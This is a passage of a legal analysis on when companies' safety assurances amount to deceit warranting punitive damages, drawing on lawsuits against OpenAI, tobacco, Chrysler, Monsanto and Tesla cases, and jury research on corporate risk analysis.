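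Kwon's denial may make one part of the plaintiffs' case easier, because he told Bond that the investigators and the legal department report to him. If he or another officer approved the decision not to call the police, the plaintiffs might not need Lehane. They would still have to prove what that officer knew about the messages and why the officer approved the decision. An executive who read the investigators' recommendation and honestly thought the threat less credible than they did would have made a terrible mistake, but might not have consciously disregarded anyone's safety.

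To claim deceit, the plaintiffs would also need a false assurance that was made before the February shooting and that someone relied on. OpenAI published its statement that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" in April 2026, so even if it were false, it could not have caused the shooting.

In the other lawsuit, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to stalk her. Her law firm, Edelson PC, also represents Tumbler Ridge victims. Doe alleges that on August 28, 2025, OpenAI closed the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and rejected his appeal later that day, after "carefully reviewing" the account. The next day it emailed him that it had closed the account by mistake, and it restored his access. Doe says a human member of the safety team made that decision. In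 November she reported the man to OpenAI, which replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" but, she alleges, did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026.

OpenAI said it was reviewing the complaint and had suspended the relevant accounts, according to the Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* (2026). Nathan Mubasher, a lawyer with no stated role in the case, told the newspaper that "a human being with full information" had made the reinstatement decision and that it would be hard to defend. But the complaint does not establish what the reviewer knew. Doe has no direct access to the man's chats and knows about the reinstatement from emails he copied to her.

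In the complaint's introduction, Doe's lawyers say that the account the reviewer examined in August contained a conversation called "Violence list expansion". Their evidence is a screenshot that the man sent Doe around September 25, nearly four weeks after OpenAI restored the account. The conversation may have existed in August, but the screenshot does not prove it. OpenAI's records should show when the conversation began and whether the reviewer opened it.

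In California, a reviewer might be too junior for his knowledge to support punitive damages against the company, even if he knew everything. Doe's lawyers could compare him with the claims employees in *Egan*, whose individual decisions amounted to policy, but the newer focus on formal policies makes that comparison harder. They might do better to show that an officer approved the rules for restoring flagged accounts while knowing that dangerous people were regaining access.

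Doe seeks punitive damages for conscious disregard of safety and has not sued for fraud. If she did, OpenAI's reply to her report could matter, because it made a checkable statement directly to a person at risk. OpenAI told her it was "carefully reviewing the information provided". If access records showed that nobody had looked at that information, the statement would be false, though the support worker who sent it may have believed it.

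### What each kind of evidence can prove

Messages between employees are often the best evidence, but an internal warning only proves that someone was worried, which doesn't establish that the company disbelieved its public statement. AI developers employ testers to raise concerns. If testers raise 200 before a release and one later comes true, the jury will see that one. The jury is then prone to hindsight bias, which MacCoun describes in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* as overestimating how predictable an outcome was once one knows that it happened.

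A plaintiff therefore has to trace the warning to whoever approved the public statement. That executive's reply is often the most useful message. If she wrote back, "I agree, but we can't say that publicly," she did not believe the statement. If she ordered a repair and thought it had worked, the same warning could help the company.

Test results are harder to dismiss as one employee's anxiety. But the developer may have tested an earlier version or changed the safeguards before release, and the results may be too general. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley point out in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) that courts in defamation cases have usually required knowledge of a particular falsehood. Knowing that a model sometimes makes false statements may not be enough. By analogy, a test showing that a chatbot makes occasional medical errors would not prove that an executive knew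 it recommended a specific lethal dose.

Depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial, can fill the gaps. Lawyers can ask an executive which reports she read and whom she consulted. Witnesses often say they don't remember, and sometimes that is true. Plaintiffs can also require the company to prepare a representative to testify on its behalf. That person has to gather information from across the company, so their answers may show what the company could have found out without showing what anyone who made a safety claim believed.

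Former employees can tell lawyers which documents to ask for and explain what the documents mean, but they often know only about their own team or the period when they worked there. Tim Marple, for example, who criticized AI companies' self-regulation in Bond's report, worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024. He may be able to explain how such teams handled threats, but his work there would not show who made the decision in June 2025. A whistleblower may also have a grievance, which is a reason to look for documents that confirm the story, but not a reason to disbelieve it.

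Press reports help mostly at the start of a case, when lawyers can use them to decide whom to question and which week's messages to request. The title of Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* shows how early theories depend on such reports. A journalist's unnamed source cannot be cross-examined, so a judge will usually keep the source's account from the jury if lawyers offer it to prove what happened inside the company. Five newspapers repeating the same anonymous account still provide only one source.

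Attorney-client privilege may keep some of the best evidence out of reach. It covers confidential communications with lawyers if their purpose is legal advice, and California juries may not hold a company's claim of privilege against it. Since OpenAI's legal department works on decisions about calling the police, the company might withhold part of the record on Tumbler Ridge. Privilege protects the advice and not the underlying facts, so it would not cover what the shooter wrote or the date an investigator read it. It also does not protect a marketing email just because a lawyer was copied, or advice sought to commit a fraud.

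### Does this teach companies not to look?

A cautious lawyer might advise a company to do less internal research if that research can become evidence of bad faith. Henderson and colleagues see this danger for AI developers. Correcting a model's harmful answers makes people safer, but it may also prove that the developer knew the model could produce them. Rules of evidence generally bar lawyers from using a repair made after the plaintiff's injury to prove that the company was at fault for that injury, but they do not protect repairs made before it. OpenAI told Canadian ministers that it would have alerted the police under its new procedures, according to The Logic, a business news outlet. Its adoption of those procedures ordinarily could not be used to prove that the old ones were culpable.

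In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, Viscusi (2015) argues that this has already happened in the car industry. Carmakers once calculated the cost of safety improvements and the number of deaths they would prevent, and juries punished them for it. He found no recent studies of this kind at General Motors, where officials were told to avoid the word "defect", and he thinks past verdicts are a likely reason. That is plausible, but the company may also have stopped for other reasons, or continued the calculations without keeping them where an outsider would find them.

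He also tested the idea on people eligible for jury service. In his first experiment, 489 participants each read about a fatal car accident. The manufacturer could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing the electrical system for $40 million, or $400 a car, but did not. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Participants read standard instructions and decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much. The versions of the case differed in whether the company had analyzed the risk and what value it had put on a life. A second experiment, with 206 participants, tested two more versions.

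| What participants read about the company | Favored punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| It did no analysis and thought any risk was not significant | 85% | $1 million |
| It did an analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| It did an analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as regulators then did | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer did an analysis, but the company did not use it | 89% | $3 million |
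| It did an analysis, and similar ones had led to safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

Surprisingly, companies that valued lives more highly faced larger awards. Viscusi suggests that participants took the company's figure as a starting point and went above it. The last version looks better for companies, but it came from a separate experiment with about a hundred people per version, so the drop from 85 to 76 percent could be due to chance.

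These numbers are weaker evidence for the objection than they appear. The company that did no analysis thought the risk was not significant, while the companies that did one had counted the likely deaths and gone ahead. Participants may have been punishing the companies for going ahead with that knowledge, which the law also treats as worse, rather than for doing the analysis. Viscusi argues in *Corporate risk analysis* that a sound analysis showing that a repair costs more than it is worth should rule out punishment altogether. That assumes jurors should accept the economist's way of deciding how much safety is enough.

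MacCoun accepted the experimental finding but doubted that hindsight bias explained it, because every participant knew about the accident and only the company's reasoning varied. He thought the results might reflect a real disagreement about values. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (2003) makes a similar point about another of Viscusi's experiments, in which an airline declined a $2,000 repair that would have prevented an expected loss of $1,500. About 84 percent of participants wanted punitive damages, but so did about 30 percent of the judges who considered the same facts. People may reasonably think a company should spend somewhat more than the expected loss to prevent deaths.

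The participants also decided alone, without hearing witnesses or deliberating. Real juries award punitive damages far less often. Feigenson cites a study of 74 counties between 1988 and 1990 in which juries awarded them in 8.6 percent of the product liability cases that plaintiffs won, though many plaintiffs never ask for them. He also notes that ExxonMobil partly sponsored the wider research program, but he declines to dismiss the findings for that reason.

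In these versions, no manufacturer had told customers that the car was safe when its own analysis showed otherwise, so the experiments are more relevant to disregard for safety than to deceit. A developer that gets a bad test result can avoid deceit by not contradicting it in public. Viscusi wants legal protection for companies' risk analyses. If that meant keeping the analyses from juries entirely, juries wouldn't see the best evidence that a company lied. A narrower rule could stop lawyers from arguing that a company was callous merely because it did a study, but still let them use the study to show that an executive knew her statement was false.

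### If the company never looked

As *Supervalu* showed, a company does not protect itself by deliberately staying ignorant. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's test for willful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that Henderson and colleagues quote, the defendant must believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid learning it. Awareness of a substantial risk is not enough. An executive who cancels a test because early results look bad could meet both conditions, but one who never suspected a problem would meet neither, however little testing her company did. In California, the person who avoided the truth would still have to be senior enough for this to count against the company.

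A duty to test can make a company liable even if it suspected nothing. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must test its products and have an expert's knowledge of their dangers. If courts apply that duty to chatbots, a developer that skips testing could have to pay compensation for dangers it should have found. It would not owe punitive damages for carelessness alone, so the duty removes only part of the advantage of not testing.

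Missing records can also count against a company, but only if they once existed. In federal court, a judge may tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable if the company already had a duty to preserve them for a lawsuit and destroyed them to keep them from the other side. Routine deletion before anyone expected a suit usually does not qualify. In *White*, the store's cameras were supposed to record around the clock, but the tape was missing several minutes from the time White took his soda. The California Supreme Court mentioned the gap without saying what the jury made of it. If a developer never ran a test, no record is missing, and the plaintiff has to show that someone senior suspected the result and chose not to run the test.

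## How have courts treated tobacco, car and weedkiller makers whose files contradicted their assurances?

Some companies investigated, found signs of danger, and told the public something more comforting. Courts have called this deceit most readily against tobacco companies. They have been less consistent with carmakers and with Monsanto, which made the weedkiller Roundup. In every case below that reached a verdict, the jury sided with the plaintiff, so appeal judges generally had to read the evidence in the plaintiff's favor. The companies disputed much of that evidence.

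### What Philip Morris said and what its scientists thought

In January 1954, soon after studies linking smoking to cancer hurt sales, Philip Morris and other cigarette makers published a joint statement in 448 newspapers. They said they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and promised to pay for research. For decades afterward, the industry mostly argued that nobody knew whether smoking caused disease. In 1965 a trade group it funded called the matter "an open question". Joseph Cullman, Philip Morris's chief executive, went further on television in 1971: "We do not believe that cigarettes are hazardous; we don't accept that."

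In *Bullock v. Philip Morris* (2011), the California Court of Appeal compared these statements with the company's own papers. A 1961 research document listed 40 carcinogens in cigarette smoke. In 1970 a company scientist wrote to the president that the industry wanted evidence "which we believe denies the allegation that cigarette smoking causes disease". William Farone, who ran applied research at the company from 1977 to 1984, testified that its scientists did not disagree about whether smoking caused disease.

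Farone also described how the company kept its results out of court. It had agreed with its competitors not to test the toxicity of cigarettes on animals in the United States, and it paid a German company to do so instead. Colleagues told him that this meant American courts could not subpoena the results. The reports usually went to the home of the research director, who passed on the findings orally and destroyed the reports.

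Jesse Williams of Oregon smoked Marlboros, eventually three packs a day, and died of lung cancer in 1997. When his family told him that cigarettes were dangerous, he answered that the companies would not sell them if that were true. When one of his sons tried to get him to read about the risks, he looked for articles that denied them. After his diagnosis, he said that the "cigarette people" had been "lying all the time". Few plaintiffs have such clear evidence that someone heard and believed a company's assurances.

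His widow sued Philip Morris for negligence and fraud, and the jury found the company liable for both. The jury awarded about $821,000 in compensation, no punitive damages for the negligence, and $79.5 million in punitive damages for the fraud. Because the same jury was considering the same death, this is a fairly direct comparison of deceit with carelessness, but it does not show how the jurors would have ranked deceit against a conscious disregard of safety.

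The trial judge cut the punitive award to $32 million, but the state's appeal judges restored the original amount. In the Oregon Supreme Court's *Williams v. Philip Morris Inc* (2006), Justice Gillette found that four of the five reprehensibility factors, including "trickery and deceit", counted against the company. The exception was financial vulnerability. He thought the company's conduct would amount to at least second-degree manslaughter under Oregon's criminal law. He wrote that Philip Morris had spread false doubts to keep people smoking while knowing that it was putting their lives at risk. The deceit was therefore part of the same plan that endangered smokers, and Gillette did not divide the punishment between the two.

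### Punishing for one smoker or for all of them

Williams's lawyer had asked the jury to think about "how many other Jesse Williams" there had been in Oregon over 40 years. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for a five-justice majority of the U.S. Supreme Court that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for injuring people who are not part of the lawsuit, because the defendant has no chance to defend itself against their claims. Philip Morris might have shown, for example, that another smoker knew the risks or ignored what the industry said.

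Jurors may still consider harm to others when deciding how reprehensible the conduct was, since such harm can show that it endangered the general public. Suppose an AI developer knowingly and falsely tells a million users that its chatbot gives reliable advice on doses of medicine, and one user who was poisoned sues. The jurors may judge the lie more harshly because it put a million people at risk, but they are not allowed to guess that a hundred others were poisoned and multiply the award by a hundred.

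It is hard to know whether jurors distinguish these two ideas. The Oregon judges had already written that if a jury cannot punish a company for certain conduct, "it is difficult to see why it may consider it at all". Justice Stevens, who wrote the majority opinion in *Gore*, dissented because he thought a jury could punish a company for harming the public. Breyer answered that where the risk of confusion is significant, states must have some procedure to guard against it, such as a suitable jury instruction.

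The punitive award was 97 times the compensation, and the justices did not decide whether that was too much. They sent the case back to Oregon, where the state's highest court upheld the full award on a procedural ground. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Dismisses Philip Morris USA Inc. v. Williams* (2009) says the Oregon judges relied on a state rule that a party cannot complain about a refused jury instruction unless the proposed wording was correct in every respect. The U.S. Supreme Court then dismissed the company's last appeal in a single sentence. Horvitz & Levy's *Oregon Supreme Court rules against Philip Morris (again)* (2011) explains that Philip Morris paid in 2009, but the plaintiffs received only 40 percent of the punitive damages because Oregon divides such awards. Lawyers who cite *Williams* for a 97:1 ratio should acknowledge that the U.S. Supreme Court never approved it.

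### The same lies at 16:1 and 9:1

Betty Bullock began smoking Philip Morris cigarettes in 1956, at 17, and was diagnosed with lung cancer in 2001. A California jury awarded her $850,000 in compensation and $28 billion in punitive damages, about 33,000 times the compensation. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $28 million. An appeal court then ordered a new trial on the amount, because the jury had not been told that it could not punish the company for harm to others. The second jury awarded $13.8 million, about 16 times the compensation, and the appeal court upheld that award in 2011.

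The judges counted all five factors against Philip Morris. On the fifth, they found evidence that the company "intended to deceive smokers and the public in general". They extended the third factor, financial vulnerability, to physical vulnerability, because nicotine made smokers eager to believe that their habit was harmless and the company had exploited that eagerness. Philip Morris argued that the people responsible had left long ago and that it was now effectively a different company. The judges thought this argument might have persuaded the jury to award less, but that it did not make $13.8 million excessive.

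The company also asked for a 1:1 ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, citing the *Exxon Valdez* case. The judges replied that the compensation in that case had been enormous and that Exxon had been reckless, with no finding of intentional misconduct. Few other courts have used the difference between recklessness and deceit to explain why one defendant should pay a higher multiple than another.

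In 2005, a different panel of California judges reviewed much the same conduct in *Boeken v. Philip Morris* and allowed a ratio of only 9:1 between punitive damages and compensation. But Richard Boeken's compensation was about $5.5 million, so his punitive award was $50 million, more than three times Bullock's. The ratio is a poor measure of how badly a court thinks a company behaved unless the cases being compared have similar compensation. One of the three judges in *Bullock* would have limited her award to 9:1 too. The California Supreme Court declined to hear *Bullock*, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Review denied in Bullock v. Philip Morris* (2011).

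### Two Chrysler vehicles

In June 2001 a speeding pickup truck rear-ended a Dodge Caravan minivan in Tennessee. The front passenger's seat collapsed backward, and the passenger's head struck eight-month-old Joshua Flax, who was in a child seat behind him. Joshua died the next day. Nobody else in the minivan was seriously hurt. Experts for both sides agreed that Joshua would have escaped serious injury if the seat had stayed upright.

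DaimlerChrysler had advertised the Caravan as a vehicle designed to protect children. The Tennessee Supreme Court's *Jeremy Flax et al. v. DaimlerChrysler Corporation et al* (2008) recounts that in 1980 a company engineering committee noted that the seatbacks had yielded to some degree in every crash test. The committee recommended no change, partly because nothing showed that the seatbacks were a significant cause of injuries. By the mid-1980s the company was receiving reports of children hurt by collapsing seats. In March 1993 a minivan safety team, which included engineers and marketing staff, agreed that the seats were inadequate to protect customers.

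Paul Sheridan, who led that team, testified that he sent the minutes to executives and later received an order to collect and destroy them. He was told the order came from the head of engineering. He collected the minutes but kept two copies in his office. In September 1994 he told his supervisor that he would go to regulators. The company disbanded the team in November, fired Sheridan in December and took the minutes from his office.

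DaimlerChrysler answered that it had designed the seats to yield because a seat that gives way absorbs energy and protects the person in it. It also said that other manufacturers used similar seats and that its own exceeded the federal standard. But the plaintiffs' expert had tested a much stronger seat from another Chrysler model, and the test dummy's head and neck accelerated less. One of the company's experts agreed that the stronger seat was reasonably safe.

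The jury found that DaimlerChrysler had been reckless and shared the blame equally with the pickup's driver. It awarded $5 million for Joshua's death, of which the company owed half, and $65.5 million in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced the punitive award to $13,367,345, cutting the ratio from about 26:1 to about 5:1, measured against the company's half. An intermediate court removed it altogether, and the Tennessee Supreme Court put it back. (The jury had also awarded Joshua's mother $32.5 million in punitive damages for her own distress. She lost all of that because she had no expert evidence of a severe emotional injury.)

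Justice Janice Holder, writing for the majority, explained why the jury could find that the company had consciously disregarded safety. She found the destruction of the minutes "particularly compelling". The company "hid the evidence", she wrote, and kept selling the Caravan as a vehicle that put safety first. She treated the concealment as a sign that executives knew about the danger. The plaintiffs did not have to prove that anyone had bought the minivan because of the advertising, which a suit for deceit would have required.

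Justice William Koch disagreed about the punitive damages. He thought there was a "genuine principled debate" about how strong a seatback should be, and suspected that Sheridan's evidence reflected an internal quarrel over how to respond to a television report. *SCOTUS refuses to review Flax punitive damages* (2009), a post on Overlawyered, a blog critical of such verdicts, also called it a "good-faith dispute" over design. Holder replied that people could honestly debate which seat was best, and this one could still be too weak for any of them to defend.

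In the other case, Charles Clark drove a 1992 Dodge Ram pickup into an intersection in front of another vehicle in Kentucky in 1993. He was not wearing a seat belt, and he died after the collision threw him from the truck. His widow argued that the door had opened because the pillar beside it was too weak. A jury assessed the loss at $471,258.26, held Chrysler responsible for half of it, and added $3 million in punitive damages, about 13 times what Chrysler owed in compensation.

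In *Dorothy Clark v. Chrysler Corporation* (2006), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky and neighboring states, cut the punitive damages to $471,258.26, twice the compensatory damages. Judge Jane Restani found "no evidence" of malice, trickery or deceit, but there was evidence that Chrysler knew the pillar design was weak. She therefore called the fifth factor, whether the harm resulted from such deceit or from mere accident, "neutral, favoring neither party". The trial judge had counted it against Chrysler because the death was not a mere accident. Under Restani's approach, a company that knows of a weakness but lies to nobody about it can fall between deceit and accident.

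Restani thought Chrysler had an honest reason for not running the test that might have exposed the weakness. General Motors had invented the test, but no other manufacturer used it, and the federal regulator had considered requiring it and decided not to. There was also no record of earlier, similar accidents, and no test showed that a stronger pillar would have kept the door shut. One of the three judges dissented and called Chrysler's conduct reprehensible, according to Day on Torts' *New Punitive Damage Decision From 6th Circuit*.

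Both vehicles met the federal standard, and a person died in each. The plaintiffs in *Flax* had evidence of injured children, a tested alternative and executives' attempts to erase their safety team's advice, while Clark's widow had nothing similar. Different courts heard the two cases, so the evidence may not explain all of the difference between 5:1 and 2:1. *Flax* is still a warning to any AI developer that plans to cite industry practice in its defense. Holder accepted that following a common practice is evidence of care, but held that it does not protect a manufacturer that knows the practice is inadequate.

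Deceit can also push the ratio up when nobody is hurt. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that made their emissions look lower in official tests than they were on the road. In suits by individual buyers, a trial judge cut the punitive damages to four times the buyers' losses. According to the law firm Severson & Werson, an appeal court held that he should have allowed eight times, because of the company's "years-long intentional deceit" and because the losses were small. That is four times the multiple that Clark's widow received for a death in a case where no lie was proven. The small losses explain part of the difference, since a low multiple of a small sum barely punishes a company.

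### One weedkiller and three juries

The Roundup cases come closer to a controlled comparison, because they involved the same company, the same product and mostly the same internal documents. Monsanto told the public that Roundup, whose active ingredient is glyphosate, was safe and did not cause cancer. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer research agency classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and other regulators disagreed, and Monsanto relied heavily on their conclusions.

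The plaintiffs all had non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Dewayne Johnson had sprayed the weedkiller as a school groundskeeper, and Edwin Hardeman and a married couple, Alva and Alberta Pilliod, had used it on their own land. Their lawyers relied on evidence that Monsanto hired an outside toxicologist, James Parry, in 1999 but declined to do several of the studies he recommended. In a 2003 email, a company toxicologist told a colleague that he could not say Roundup was not a carcinogen, because Monsanto had not done the necessary tests on the full product. Other documents suggested that employees had ghostwritten scientific papers and planned a public outcry against the cancer agency before it announced its decision.

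| Case | Jury: compensation | Jury: punitive | After review: compensation | After review: punitive | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Johnson* | $39.3 million | $250 million | $10.3 million | $10.3 million | 1:1 |
| *Hardeman* | $5.3 million | $75 million | $5.3 million | $20 million | 3.8:1 |
| *Pilliod* (two plaintiffs) | $55 million | $2 billion | $17 million | $69 million | 4:1 |

In *Hardeman*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal court in San Francisco thought that Monsanto deserved punishment and that the jury could reasonably conclude the company cared more about managing public opinion than about finding out whether its product was safe. But he cut the punitive award from about 14 times the compensation to less than four times. He wrote in 2019 that there was no evidence Monsanto had known glyphosate caused cancer and concealed it, and that this distinguished the company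 from the tobacco companies. The Ninth Circuit upheld the reduced award in 2021.

A California appeal court took a harsher view of Monsanto in *Pilliod* that year. It described years of repeated, profit-driven conduct in reckless disregard of the health of customers who didn't know of the risk. But it was describing recklessness, and none of these plaintiffs had sued for fraud. Their claims were about the product's design and missing warning, so no jury had to decide whether a Monsanto employee had told a lie that the plaintiffs believed.

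The 2003 email might have supported such a claim. Anyone at Monsanto who had read it and then announced that tests proved the full product harmless could have been lying about the tests, even if they believed the product was harmless.

The three ratios don't measure how badly Monsanto behaved in each case. The judges in *Johnson* chose 1:1 largely because the compensation was already high and most of it was for suffering rather than lost earnings or medical bills. Johnson still received about $10 million in punitive damages, compared with $20 million for Hardeman. The trials also differed. Chhabria, for example, had his jury decide whether Roundup had caused the cancer before it heard most of the evidence about Monsanto's conduct. A company facing many suits over the same documents should probably expect this much variation even if every judge applies the law correctly.

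### What *Durnell* changed

A plaintiff with the same evidence might now lose before a jury considers punitive damages. On June 25, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, a Missouri case about Roundup. Federal pesticide law bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. According to Holland & Knight (2026), Justice Brett Kavanaugh held that John Durnell's claim would have imposed such a requirement by making Monsanto add a cancer warning to a label that the EPA had approved without one. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch.

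Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Holds FIFRA Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims* (2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit and the California courts had taken the opposite view. The three earlier awards had depended on that view, but those judgments were already final. The justices decided who may require a warning on a pesticide, so their ruling neither confirms nor undermines the juries' view of Monsanto's honesty.

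*Durnell* may make proof of deceit more valuable. A claim that a company should have said more on its label conflicts with a federal decision about what the label must say, but a claim that it lied in a television interview usually doesn't, since the company could have stopped lying. Cigarette law makes a similar distinction. Federal law bars certain claims about cigarette advertising and promotion after July 1, 1969, so Bullock's jury limited its findings on failure to warn and concealment to the period before that date. It did not limit its findings of intentional misrepresentation and false promise in this way.

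The law firm Dechert expects Kavanaugh's reasoning to apply to other products covered by similar federal statutes, including over-the-counter drugs and cosmetics. An AI developer could use that reasoning only if Congress let a federal body set warnings for AI systems and barred states from requiring different ones.

### From recklessness to deceit

The tobacco companies and Monsanto both attacked outside science, but only the tobacco companies' attacks became central to a fraud verdict. Philip Morris's research director told a subordinate that his job was to cast doubt on research that contradicted the industry. This was deceitful because the company's scientists already agreed with the research. A company that honestly thinks a study is wrong can attack it without deceiving anyone. In *Echeverria*, Johnson & Johnson avoided punitive damages over talc partly because outside bodies had made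 much the same criticisms as it had.

Hiding evidence is more incriminating, but it can be ambiguous too. The person who ordered the destruction of the minivan team's minutes may have believed the team was right, or may have thought it was wrong and feared how a plaintiff's lawyer would use its conclusions. Philip Morris's conduct is harder to explain innocently. The company tested its cigarettes abroad to keep the results out of American courts, and its research director destroyed the written reports that reached him, while the company told the public that more research was needed.

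The company's settled belief therefore matters most, and the other evidence matters mainly as a way to prove it. In *Hardeman*, Judge Chhabria contrasted Monsanto, which he thought did not much want to know whether its weedkiller caused cancer, with the tobacco companies, which knew that their products did. That distinction can be too generous to a company that avoids finding out. A company has shut its eyes to the facts, which Lord Herschell counted as fraud, if it refuses a toxicologist's recommended studies because it fears the results, but not if it refuses because it thinks the studies are badly designed.

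Senior people at both Philip Morris and DaimlerChrysler also received the evidence. The memo about denying the link to disease went to Philip Morris's president, and Sheridan sent his team's joint conclusion to executives.

### How far the comparison reaches AI

The comparison works best for claims about what a model does. If a developer says that its chatbot refuses to help users plan suicide, but its own tests show the chatbot helping, the test logs are similar evidence to DaimlerChrysler's crash videos. Both record the failure directly, so nobody needs a population study to show that the seat fell backward or that the chatbot helped. The developer can still argue about how often the failure occurs in ordinary use, or say that it fixed the problem before release, but it cannot say that the science is unsettled about what the chatbot did in the test.

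Claims about a product's effect on health are harder to prove false. By the late 1950s, doctors and scientists generally agreed, with support from several large studies, that smoking caused lung cancer. Research into whether chatbots cause delusions or suicide is far newer, and it has to separate the chatbot's effect from whatever trouble led a person to confide in it. An AI executive who says the evidence is inconclusive may be telling the truth, unlike Cullman. On health claims, an AI developer is in roughly Monsanto's position, and plaintiffs will probably find it easier to prove indifference to safety than deceit.

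But uncertain science does not excuse a developer that lies about the uncertainty itself, as the cigarette makers did. Suppose a developer's researchers all conclude from private usage data that long conversations make some users' delusions worse, and the company announces that it has seen no sign of a problem. That announcement would be false even if the researchers turned out to be wrong about the cause, because the company had seen signs of a problem.

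AI developers also publish more than the tobacco companies did. Philip Morris kept its 1961 list of carcinogens secret, while a system card may list a model's dangerous failures on the day of its release. Most AI cases are therefore unlikely to involve a decades-long conspiracy of silence. They will probably look more like *Flax*, which involved a dispute inside the company, a product on sale to families, and an argument about whether executives rejected their safety team's advice or concealed it.

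The tobacco companies repeated the same denials about much the same product for more than 40 years, so plaintiffs could show what a company believed in 1961 and what it was still telling the public in 1984. An AI developer may replace its model several times a year, so a warning about one version does not prove what anyone believed about the next, unless later tests found the same fault or nobody tested the new version.

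The *Bullock* judges counted smokers' addiction as a vulnerability because Philip Morris had deliberately exploited it. A lawyer could make the same argument for a lonely teenager who depended on a chatbot, if the developer knew about such dependence and encouraged it while assuring parents that the product was safe. The plaintiff would still need evidence, as Williams's family had, that somebody heard the assurance and acted on it.

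## What have juries decided about technology companies' safety claims?

Tesla's driver-assistance software and the social media apps of Meta and Google are more like chatbots than cigarettes or weedkiller are. Three recent trials concerned these products, and all three juries found against the companies. Only the New Mexico jury decided that a company had made false or misleading statements about safety. It did so under a consumer-protection statute, and its verdict led to civil penalties, not punitive damages.

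| Trial | What the jury found | Were the company's statements false? | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benavides v. Tesla* (Florida, 2025) | Tesla was partly responsible for a fatal crash, on claims of defective design and failure to warn | Not decided | $200 million in punitive damages |
| *New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) | Meta made false or misleading statements and took unfair advantage of children | Yes, or at least misleading | $375 million in civil penalties |
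| First Los Angeles social media trial (2026) | Meta and YouTube were negligent, failed to warn, and acted with "malice, oppression or fraud" | Not decided separately | $3 million in punitive damages |

### What Tesla said about Autopilot and what it knew

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, which keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, but requires the driver to watch the road. McGee was pressing the accelerator and going about 62 miles an hour when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries. The Tesla had detected the stop sign and the Tahoe, but it neither braked nor warned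 McGee about them.

In her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida reviewed Tesla's earlier publicity. Tesla said in one commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" because the car was driving itself. Tesla had staged parts of the commercial, and one of its cars crashed during filming. In 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem" and said that Teslas on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. He also said he was confident that the car's radar would detect anything large or dense, even "an alien spaceship", and that the car would brake for it.

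Tesla also had warnings that drivers were misusing the system. After an earlier fatal crash, the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattentive drivers. The agency sent its report to six carmakers, including Tesla, and Tesla did not respond. Tesla wrote in its manual that automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but its software let drivers use it on roads like the one McGee was on.

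Tesla also had a record of McGee's behavior. In the three months he owned the car, he had 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often pulled over, put the car into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla did not significantly restrict his use of it.

There was less evidence that Tesla's publicity had confused people. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, about 7 percent, thought the car could drive itself. The victims' lawyers could use the survey to argue that Tesla knew some drivers had dangerously misunderstood the system, but Tesla could respond that 93 percent had not. Mary Cummings, an expert for the victims, acknowledged that she had no scientific study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused users.

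### Why the Tesla verdict was not about lying

The plaintiffs sued for negligent misrepresentation, defects in the car, and inadequate warnings. Bloom dismissed the misrepresentation claim before trial because Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had not relied on anything Tesla said. She noted that Florida extends liability further for fraud than for negligent misrepresentation, but the plaintiffs had not sued for fraud.

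Even McGee may not have relied on Tesla's statements. He thought Autopilot would stop for a parked car, and he had probably watched videos on Tesla's website or elsewhere online. But there was no evidence that he had seen the commercial or heard Musk's claims. He also testified that he knew the car could not drive itself and that stopping at signs was his job. Jesse Williams, by contrast, had told his family that he believed the tobacco companies.

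Bloom still let the jury consider punitive damages, mainly because Tesla had the technology to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads but had not done so, even though investigators had warned it of the danger. She also pointed to public statements that "arguably misrepresented" the system's risks and limits. A few months earlier, in *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeals court had refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. It found that the system was "state-of-the-art" and met industry and regulatory standards. Bloom thought the plaintiffs in her case had better evidence of what Tesla knew and could have fixed.

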